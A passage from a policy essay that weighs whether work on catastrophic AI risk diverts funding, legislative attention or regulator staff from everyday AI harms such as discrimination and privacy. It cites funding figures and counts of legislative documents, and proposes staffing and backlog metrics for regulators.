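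Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe cases where a safeguard for one concern damages another. Methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They call for systematic research into such conflicts. A framework that covers both kinds of harm should draw on that research, because a safeguard can harm people even when it doesn't divert attention from other harms.

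Neither study shows that safety research has taken anything away from ethics research. A specialist in hiring bias has little reason to discuss loss of control, so a paper may leave out the other field only because it is specialised. Safety research may also have recruited people who would never have studied discrimination. To test for distraction, someone would have to track researchers and jobs over time and check whether universities that created jobs in safety cut jobs in ethics.

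### What is known about money

There appears to be no dataset showing whether funding for work on catastrophic harms has reduced funding for work on everyday ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions their work leaves open.

Some individual funding amounts are public. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a fund for public-interest work on AI, with $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the fund's first grants, in May 2026, totaled $18.1 million.

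These figures suggest that work on catastrophic risk has richer private donors. They are not totals for either side, because they leave out governments, companies, civil rights groups that work on AI, and much else.

They also do not show where the $351 million would otherwise have gone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder concerned with catastrophe, gave about 86 percent of its 2025 money to AI and about 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If such donors stopped worrying about AI, they might well spend more on preventing pandemics and nothing extra on discrimination. Displacement is more likely within a single budget, such as that of a regulator or of a company with one team for all AI harms.

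### What legislators write about

Nobody seems to record how many hours legislators spend on each kind of harm, so the nearest substitute is a count of what they write. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model classified each document by whether it mentioned a risk and whether it described measures against that risk in detail.

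| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Attention to catastrophic harms has clearly not displaced attention to everyday ones in these documents. But the count gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes, that can apply to AI without mentioning it. It also combines all six years, so it cannot show whether attention to one harm fell as attention to the other rose.

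In the American states, everyday harms from AI get more attention than catastrophic ones. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 18 state committees on AI. It found that 61 percent of the reports raised discrimination or toxic content, but only 13 percent, or two or three reports, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) sorted state AI bills by subject. Automated decisions and other high-risk uses accounted for 11.7 percent of these bills and employment for 9.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for AI safety and 2.9 percent for frontier models.

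*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, far more than on any other AI topic. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) cites a New York University count of 109 AI laws of all kinds enacted by the states by 1 July. Bill counts are a crude measure, since one contested law on frontier models may take up more of a legislature's time than twenty short bills. Still, the counts are not evidence that fear of extinction has taken over the states' agendas.

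The European Union postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI but not those on large models. This looks like a better example of distraction, but governments and companies blamed the delay on missing technical standards. The *International AI Safety Report* is a clearer case of attention shifting within one body, because it left bias and privacy to others in 2026. Whether anything was lost depends on how well the UN's scientific panel covers those topics.

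The distraction argument also leaves out enthusiasm about AI's benefits, which competes with both kinds of harm for attention. The state committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks in agriculture. Ten of the sixteen participants in a series of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 were industry representatives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) concludes that talk of AI's potential at those hearings drew attention away from current harms. President Trump's administration dismantled the previous government's AI policies because it considered them barriers to innovation, not because it feared extinction.

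### What an institution should track

An institution that uses one framework for both harms can measure its own behaviour without waiting for better research, and it should start with staff and budget. For example, a hypothetical regulator with 35 investigators might respond to a frightening incident by putting ten more people on catastrophic harms.

| | Before | If it hires ten people | If it moves ten people |
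|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on everyday harms | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Staff on catastrophic harms | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Share working on everyday harms | 86% | 67% | 57% |

If a regulator hires new staff to work on catastrophic harms, the share of its staff working on everyday harms falls, even though their number stays the same. If it moves existing staff instead, both the share and the number fall. The regulator should therefore publish staff numbers as well as shares, and record every transfer between the two kinds of work. It should do the same for spending. Work that addresses both kinds of harm, such as checking whether a test is valid, should be listed separately so that it isn't all counted under one of them.

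The number of cases closed shows whether the staff achieve anything. For everyday harms, the regulator can count complaints decided, payments restored and systems corrected. It will have few complaints about catastrophic harms, so for those it should count incident reports investigated, developers' tests repeated and faulty safeguards fixed. Comparing 900 complaints with six repeated tests would be meaningless, so the regulator should compare each figure with the same figure from earlier periods. It should also account for how difficult the cases were, because an office under pressure can improve its total by closing the easy ones.

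The most revealing figure is the number of reported harms that nobody has assessed. Suppose the regulator receives 1,200 reports of discrimination in one year and assesses 900, leaving 300 waiting. The next year it receives 1,500 and again assesses 900. Its output is the same, but the backlog has tripled to 900. The regulator should record when each report arrived, what kind of harm it concerned and when someone first looked at it. The same record should include warnings about dangerous models from a developer's employees or outside researchers, since these can also go unread.

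A short queue of complaints can also mean that victims do not know what happened to them, as with the people whose data SyRI processed. The regulator should therefore inspect some systems and models chosen at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and compare what it finds with what people have reported.

With these records, a regulator could test whether the distraction argument holds for its own work. After an event such as the break-in at Hugging Face, it could check whether staff spent fewer hours on discrimination in the following months and whether the queue of unread complaints grew. After a benefits scandal, it could run the same check on its work on frontier models. If either queue grew because staff had moved to other work, managers could send them back or hire replacements before reports became too old to investigate.
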